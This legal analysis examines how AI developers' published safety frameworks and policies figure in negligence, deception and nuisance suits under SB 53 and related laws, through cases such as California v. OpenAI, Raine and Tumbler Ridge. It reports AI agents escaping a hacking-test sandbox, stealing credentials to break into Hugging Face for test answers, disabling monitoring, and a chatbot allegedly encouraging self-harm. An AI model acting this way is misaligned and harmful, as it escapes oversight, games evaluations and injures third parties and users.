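SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law that does so. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal lawyers to challenge some state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The June 2026 order described by Latham & Watkins created a voluntary federal review of new models. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released only a discussion draft of a federal bill.

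According to the Springfield Business Journal, Governor JB Pritzker complained when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because the large developers operate in all three states.

California and New York may let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act, so a strong enough federal standard could replace the developer's duty under Illinois law to follow its own framework.

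### Negligence per se

The server owner would like to argue that D was negligent simply because it broke the law. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking certain safety statutes counts as negligence without further proof of carelessness. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) requires that the statute be "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes" and that the victim belong to the class of people it is meant to protect. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian meets both conditions.

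The effect of the doctrine depends on the state. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. New York courts treat the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, a violation is strong initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably. Even in New York, the owner would have to prove that the violation caused the damage.

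D would first object that SB 53 is about transparency, not safety. The law's name supports this, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill as a transparency requirement in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025. But the owner has the stronger argument. SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow what it published, which a legislature concerned only with disclosure would have no reason to do. The legislature also listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned it.

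The class of protected people shouldn't cause much difficulty either. The legislature wrote that mandatory reporting was needed for the "protection of the public", and the law covers damage to property. Traffic laws also protect nearly everybody, which weakens any objection from D that the class is too broad.

The owner will find it harder to show that the statute was meant to prevent this type of accident. An agent that escapes and attacks somebody's servers without human supervision has done what the definition of catastrophic risk describes, except that the damage is far below $1 billion. The owner could say that small and large escapes begin in the same way and that the same monitoring prevents both. D could reply that the legislature made size part of the definition. A statute that requires dam owners to plan for a collapse that would flood a town doesn't obviously protect one farmer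 from a leaking pipe. A court could reasonably accept either argument, though D's fits the wording more closely.

Courts also ask whether the legislature intended to rule out this use of the statute. D's argument would go like this:

1. Only the attorney general can recover penalties for breaking a framework.
2. The legislature therefore wanted a public official to decide which violations to pursue.
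3. If every violation counted as negligence, private plaintiffs would be enforcing the frameworks too.
4. So a court should not treat a violation as negligence per se.

SB 53 gives some support to step 2. It lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, which shows that the legislature knew how to authorize private lawsuits when it wanted them. D could also cite *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), which reports that the final law traded away liability provisions. In New York and Illinois, D could point to clauses stating that the laws create no private right of action.

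Step 3 is the weak point. A private right of action lets someone sue over a violation of a statute. The server owner doesn't need one, because people could already sue for negligence over property damage. The restriction in SB 53 applies to civil penalties, not to compensation, and all three laws leave existing remedies in place. Giving only the attorney general the power to enforce a statute therefore doesn't rule out negligence per se, but it gives a court some reason to hesitate before applying it.

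A bigger problem for the owner is that D wrote the standard. When a legislature sets a speed limit, it decides how fast is too fast for every driver. SB 53 contains no such decision about monitoring. Negligence per se would therefore bring back the unequal treatment that Justice Hooker objected to in 1904. The California legislature accepted such treatment for penalties of up to $1 million, but it didn't say it wanted the same for damages, which have no such limit.

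The mismatch in scale and the fact that D wrote the rule make a court more likely to reject negligence per se. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but no court appears to have decided the question.

Even if a court accepted the doctrine, D might have an excuse. Section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* excuses a defendant that used reasonable care in trying to comply, or for whom complying would have been more dangerous than not complying. D could use the first excuse if a power failure had knocked out the monitor and its backup, but would have trouble using it if its engineer had turned the monitor off to save time. Section 15 also excuses a defendant misled by the confusing way a statute's requirements were presented to the public, but D could hardly use that excuse if it had written the confusing words itself.

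### The violation as ordinary evidence

If the owner can't use negligence per se, D's framework can still be ordinary evidence of what reasonable care required. The laws don't change existing remedies, so a judge could admit the framework on the same terms as before. The California legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests it didn't think publishing a framework was enough.

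The laws could also weaken some objections to admitting company rules. Virginia courts exclude private rules, but the owner could argue that a rule isn't wholly private once a state has ordered the company to publish and obey it. In New York, the owner could argue that D's promise can't be stricter than the law if the law requires D to keep it. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because New York's test compares a rule with ordinary care, and a statute can require more than ordinary care does. D could still argue that its promise was stricter than ordinary care requires.

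The Chicago bus passenger lost his verdict partly because the judge had described the transit authority's manual as though it had the force of law. From 2028, a large developer's framework will have some of that force in Illinois. The owner might then ask the judge to give the jury the standard instruction on violations of statutes. A careful judge would probably refuse, or at least explain that the legislature required D to follow its framework but did not decide that everything in it was necessary.

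Jurors may give a violation too much weight if they hear that D "broke the law". A judge worried about this could admit the promise and the evidence that D broke it, but exclude any mention of SB 53. That would keep the useful part of the evidence, since the law didn't change what D's engineers knew about monitoring.

The laws also create more documents for the owner to request. A developer must give California regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, but the owner could request D's copies in discovery. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years.

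### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own policies. The first accusation, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

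OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Based on indirect tests and expert judgment, OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

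The dispute shows that a legally binding promise can still be unclear. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a misleading statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but there is no such defence for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI had honestly misread its own policy, it could still owe a penalty, although the size would depend on how serious the violation was.

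The September accusation was, on its face, about documentation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three violations in 2026.

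OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI had tied safeguards to each tier, so skipping an assessment could mean that nobody noticed a safeguard was necessary. A plaintiff whose servers an agent had damaged couldn't normally rely on the missing tier label alone. They would have to prove which tier the model belonged in, which safeguard that tier required, and that the safeguard would have stopped the agent.

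### Why the July escape fell outside SB 53's reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a flaw in the service that supplied them with software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. This incident is the closest real event to D's accident, but California said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

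SB 53 requires reports of only four kinds of incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and one involves harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack other systems, so the exclusion doesn't cover that evaluation, although KQED wrote that it expressly does. The incident still may not have been reportable, because exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deceiving the developer.

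The duty to report an incident is separate from the duty to follow a framework. A developer can owe a penalty for breaking its framework even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could therefore have violated SB 53 in the July escape if its framework covered the test and it didn't do what it had promised. A plaintiff also doesn't need a reportable incident to sue for negligence. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure and isolated, an accusation of carelessness that doesn't depend on what California's reporting rules cover.

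OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover incidents that include conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. If California adopted that rule, the server owner would have a much better case for negligence per se, because the legislature itself would have required the monitoring with escapes like D's in mind.

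### Weaker promises instead of no promises

Courts that exclude a company's strict rules from evidence worry that admitting them would lead companies to stop writing them. A large developer in California must publish a framework covering all ten subjects, but it can still replace a definite promise with a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

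Developers would be tempted to make weak promises even if juries never saw their frameworks, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking a strict promise but not for keeping a weak one. Letting juries see the frameworks may add to this temptation, since damages could far exceed $1 million. But the penalty alone may not be enough to make a developer keep its promises. Suppose D saves $300,000 a year by leaving its monitoring off and would owe at most one $1 million penalty a year. D would save money overall if its chance of paying the full penalty was below 30 percent. The risk of a negligence claim gives D another reason to keep the monitoring on.

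Developers can also divide their promises between documents. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep separate frameworks for legal compliance. A developer might put cautious language in the document it files under SB 53 and its ambitious promises in the other. This could help the developer against the attorney general, although SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might count both documents. Splitting the promises would help much less against the server owner, who can offer either document as evidence of what careful developers do.

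A weak framework also carries risks. The standard of ordinary care doesn't fall just because D promises less. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, jurors can compare D's with several others and ask why only D's doesn't mention monitoring. If D weakens an existing promise, it must publish its reasons, and it would be embarrassing to admit that it was worried about lawsuits.

Regulators could also influence how much detail developers provide. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to design their own practices and government can check their claims. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If the state accepts vague frameworks, developers will have little reason to write more detailed ones.

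### Bills that would shield developers

Some bills would make publishing a safety document a defence to a lawsuit. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill separate from the law the state enacted, would protect frontier developers from liability for certain very large harms if they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety protocols and transparency reports. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors use in their work. It would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over the AI's errors if they published information about how the model worked and was meant to behave.

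Neither bill would help D much. The damage to the servers is too small for the Illinois bill, and the other bill doesn't fit because the owner isn't a professional's client. Strangely, under the Illinois approach, D could be liable if it carelessly let an agent destroy $500,000 of servers, but might owe nothing if the agent did billions of dollars of damage.

Such shields also raise the Michigan court's concern about companies that protect themselves by writing bad rules. A developer that published a lax protocol could be better protected than a careful competitor that missed a publication deadline. A shield that also required the developer to follow its protocol would be better, but it would still favor developers that promise little. It would also make the protocol a central issue in every case, since the plaintiff would have to show that the developer broke it.

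An early version of California's SB 813 would have avoided part of this problem, because someone other than the developer would have judged the developer's safeguards. It offered developers certified by state-approved private bodies a defence against some injury and property claims. By contrast, a developer can comply fully with all three enacted laws and still be negligent.

### The European Union

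The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning serious risks that could spread widely across society or the economy. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, following it and giving it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. An injured person may therefore learn less from the summary than from an American framework.

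Following the code isn't conclusive proof that a developer has complied with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines don't compensate anyone, and national law usually determines whether a breach also supports a claim for damages.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful to injured people. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The server owner couldn't use it, because D hadn't yet released its agent and because the directive doesn't cover property used only for business. A family might be able to use it if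 a released agent destroyed their photographs.

The directive has a rule similar to negligence per se, under which a court must presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. D's own framework wouldn't count as a mandatory requirement. The family might rely on the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, but D could answer that one family's lost photographs aren't a systemic risk. The directive's disclosure rules would probably help the family more. If they presented a plausible claim, a court could order D to hand over relevant evidence, which might include its test results and monitoring procedures. If D refused, the court would have to presume that the agent was defective.

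## Developers' policies in the lawsuits against AI companies

The server owner is suing D for negligence. Most of the plaintiffs now suing AI companies are states, nonprofits, or people who blame a chatbot for a death or injury, and many of them rely on other legal theories, alone or alongside negligence. The theory determines what a company's own policy has to prove.

### What each theory requires

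A developer's safety policy is some evidence of the standard of care that a negligence claim requires, and it can also be the false or misleading statement that a deception claim requires. Suppose a developer promised that two people would watch every cyber test but used only one, which is all a careful developer would have used. A negligence claim should fail, but a deception claim could succeed. A developer that promised nothing may still be careless, but a deception claim against it could not rest on a broken promise.

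New York's objection to rules stricter than the law therefore matters little in a deception case, because if a company falsely told the public it was being unusually careful, the strictness of its promise makes the deception worse.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, which could include SB 53. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement. Courts can order a company to stop the practice and return money, and public officials can also seek civil penalties, but the law doesn't provide damages, so it would be of little use to the server owner.

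A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of many people. The state can prove one without showing that a company broke a promise, but company documents can help show that the company knew of the danger. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes.

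Judges usually decide these claims without a jury. The Supreme Court of California held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, and a judge also decides whether to order a company to end a nuisance. As in England, there is therefore little risk that jurors will mistake a company's rule for the law.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

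California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. He alleges that OpenAI instead "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

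The state pleads all of this on "information and belief", which means it expects to prove the facts but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. To prove the allegation about internal policies, it will have to identify each policy and show that the policy was in force in July and covered research tests as well as released products.

The policies matter to the deception claim because they may show a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. The way OpenAI learned of the attack suggests that its monitoring was missing, that the monitoring failed, or that nobody acted on the alerts. The state's case would be stronger if monitoring was missing or alerts were ignored. If a monitor ran throughout but missed the agents, a statement that OpenAI monitored its tests would be literally true, and the state would have to argue that it was still misleading.

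The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is strong evidence of a continuing danger, which the state must show for its nuisance claim. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the July attack, unless the state can show how many of the incidents came earlier. The state does allege that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack.

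OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, this would be an argument from industry custom, which is not conclusive under *The T.J. Hooper*. The argument is riskier against a deception claim, because if every lab knew that nobody could reliably control these models, OpenAI had less reason to assure the public that its test environments would contain them.

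Pusateri also pointed to the safeguards OpenAI has added since July. Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates, so the judge has to consider whether the danger continues, and OpenAI will want its newer safeguards in evidence. The state can respond that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Boone reported that the complaint cites this disclosure.

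Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state might be able to enforce it directly, without proving that anybody was careless or misled. But the title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute.

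### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order, not money. The nonprofits allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

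Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They cite Anthropic's November 10 securities filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and remarks by the chief executives of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX.

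Such statements would prove very little in a lawsuit over a particular accident. Amodei's estimate, for example, doesn't show that Anthropic should have expected a particular agent to attack a particular server. But the nonprofits are asking a judge to prevent future harm, so a general prediction is more relevant to their case. Each statement is also an admission only by the company whose executive made it, so Elon Musk's remarks about "summoning the demon" are not an admission by Google.

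These quotations support a claim that the companies' conduct is unfair or unlawful better than a claim of deception, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger it has warned people about. The complaint alleges that the companies' systems are already breaking the law. Its examples include an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

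The companies' obvious answer to the charge that they have no plan is to produce their safety frameworks, and the nonprofits could then cite the qualifications in those frameworks. But the nonprofits will first have to show that they are entitled to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, although the Supreme Court of California decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff and resources to counter the practice it objects to.

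### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at sixteen. According to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm, his parents say that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid and that it later encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in how to do it. The *Complaint* that Edelson PC filed for the family includes claims for strict product liability and negligence, based on the product's design and lack of warnings.

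The Raine family relies on OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave and on the output of its moderation system, which scans chats for dangerous material. The family alleges that ChatGPT's instructions once required it to refuse to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI told the model in May 2024 not to end such conversations, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of fully disallowed content. The family also alleges that the moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that OpenAI never intervened.

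The earlier guidance is evidence that refusing was feasible, because OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to do it. California's rule excluding evidence of later safety measures doesn't apply, because OpenAI made these changes before Adam died and, according to his family, they made ChatGPT less safe. Even so, the earlier guidance may not represent reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that abruptly ending a conversation can leave a suicidal person more isolated, and the jury would need an expert's help to decide whether that was a good reason for the change.

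Most of the objections to internal rules don't apply to the flags, because the flags are findings. An automatic flag doesn't prove that a person knew anything, and a system that scans a huge number of chats will produce many false alarms. But 377 flags on one teenager's account are hard to dismiss as false alarms. A jury could find that a careful company would have set its system to respond to such a pattern, even if it couldn't respond to every flag.

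OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms may support an argument that a user shared the blame, but a company whose software repeatedly flags a user as in danger can't assume that he is following them.

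Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization, announced another suit in October over the death of fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that its safeguards were insufficient for someone his age. A rule on self-harm might not fit such a case if the early conversations didn't mention self-harm.

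### Tumbler Ridge and the rule on calling the police

A shooter in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people on February 10, 2026. According to allegations made on behalf of Maya Gebala, a twelve-year-old who was gravely injured, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). A safety team allegedly urged management to tell the authorities, but management only shut down the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account until after the attack.

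In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Canadian police, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation.

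OpenAI had a written rule for this decision. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes it as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's reviewers told the people above them about the threat, unlike the reviewer in the example of D's rule, and the dispute is about what those people did next. They may not have broken OpenAI's rule either. Investigators may have thought the threat credible, but the rule also required it to be imminent, and the attack came more than seven months later. If OpenAI followed its rule, the families can still argue that the rule was too lax, but they would need evidence from outside OpenAI of when a careful company calls the police.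 The investigators' recommendation would then be more useful than the rule, because it shows what the people who had read the messages thought was necessary.

By late February, OpenAI had said that recent changes to its policy would have led it to report the messages, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The date of each change matters because the families couldn't use a change made after the shooting to prove negligence. If OpenAI had already changed the rule before February 10, they could ask why nobody had rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old one.

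OpenAI's safety policies matter in these lawsuits only if OpenAI owed the victims a duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI's motion to dismiss denies that it has the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The Supreme Court of California recognized that duty in *Tarasoff* (1976) as an exception to the rule that people needn't control what others do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, and also says it couldn't have known what the shooter planned.

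The families have two ways around this. They can argue that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, in which case the ordinary duty of care would apply, or that OpenAI took on a duty by reviewing dangerous accounts. California law holds people responsible for carelessly performing a protective service, but generally only if the carelessness increased the danger, somebody relied on the service, or the service carried out a duty already owed to the victim. The people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know that OpenAI was reviewing accounts, so the first argument looks stronger.

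OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the product didn't encourage the attack, but they also suggest that the software had many opportunities to detect what kind of user this was.

### The state suits of October 2026

On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints and identified false claims of safety as the main charge. The states point to OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Iowa added a count on the testing of autonomous agents.

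A pledge of computing power for research is good evidence for a deception claim because someone can measure whether the company kept it. It would be nearly useless to an injured user suing for negligence, who would have to show that the missing research would have prevented the injury.

Florida had sued in June. According to PPC Land (2026), its complaint combines claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Attorney General asserts personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but only information and belief about everything else. Plaintiffs can read published policies before discovery begins, which helps explain why early complaints quote them so heavily.

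### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer's safety framework is evidence of the standard of care. The rulings so far concern earlier stages of these cases.

A mother sued Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, in one of the few decisions on a motion to dismiss in these lawsuits. The judge found that the company could owe users a duty of care and that its app could count as a product, at least where the alleged defect was in the app's design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided what care the company should have taken.

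A California state court's February 3 order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* and other suits together before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, according to which four of the eight cases it discussed included negligence per se claims. The judge may therefore have to decide which rules have the force of law before deciding how much weight to give OpenAI's own rules.

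In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His family says ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI wanted the state cases to go first. According to the Daily Journal, Seeborg reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. If other judges agree, a document showing that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal won't automatically prove that it should have expected a murder.

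Two rulings concern access to chat logs. In a case about an alleged stalker, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiff's lawyers the man's logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to keep the shooter's chats sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and that the judge still allowed narrow redactions. OpenAI may face the same test if it tries to seal its internal rules.

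| Case | Document relied on | Offered to prove | Legal theory | Defence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Safety assurances; internal policies | Assurances were misleading; danger continues | Unfair competition, nuisance | Every major lab has this problem; safeguards are now stronger | Filed November 2026 |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Executives' warnings; securities filing | Companies know they can't control the risk | Unfair competition | No formal answer due yet | Filed November 2026 |
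| Raine v. OpenAI | Model behavior rules; moderation flags | Safer design was feasible; OpenAI had notice | Product liability, negligence | User broke the terms; ChatGPT urged him to get help | Joined with other cases in San Francisco |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Police-referral rule; staff recommendation | OpenAI knew of the threat and should have reported it | Negligence, aiding and abetting | No duty to warn; threshold not met | Motion to dismiss pending |
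| Eight states v. OpenAI | Safety pledges; age ratings | Claims of safety were false | Mainly deception | Protections exist and are improving | Filed October 2026 |

### The strongest document under California law

The best of these documents for a negligence claim is probably OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company states that its "environments are continuously monitored". Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in a California state court and offered that statement as evidence.

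Hugging Face would first have to deal with the rule on purely economic loss. D's agent damaged the servers themselves, but if OpenAI's agents only read files and stole credentials, Hugging Face's main loss might be the cost of investigating and cleaning up. OpenAI would argue that negligence law doesn't cover that cost. Hugging Face would be in a much better position if the agents had corrupted its data or disabled its machines.

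The judge would probably admit OpenAI's sentence about monitoring under *Dillenbeck* if Hugging Face showed that the sentence was in force in July. OpenAI could object that *Dillenbeck* concerned instructions to employees, while this sentence only describes what the company does. But that difference helps Hugging Face show that monitoring was feasible. D promised to monitor its tests in the future, whereas OpenAI wrote that it was already monitoring, so OpenAI could hardly argue that monitoring was impossible.

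OpenAI's better objection is that the sentence may be about outsiders stealing models rather than agents getting out. The internal procedures for the July test would help settle that. If they required staff to watch the agents, Hugging Face could offer the procedures as evidence too. The judge should then tell jurors, as in *Powell*, that OpenAI's rules are "not the law".

Causation looks easier to prove than in many versions of D's case, because this attack reportedly lasted about 60 hours. If a working monitor had alerted someone in the first hour, and that person had shut the agents down an hour later, about 58 hours of the attack would have been avoided. Hugging Face would still have to show which of its losses came after those first two hours.

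The police-referral rule is more closely connected to a death, and jurors would understand it at once, but it is legally weaker. OpenAI may have complied with it, and the victims must establish a duty before a breach can matter. Hugging Face has less difficulty establishing a duty, apart from the question of economic loss, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.
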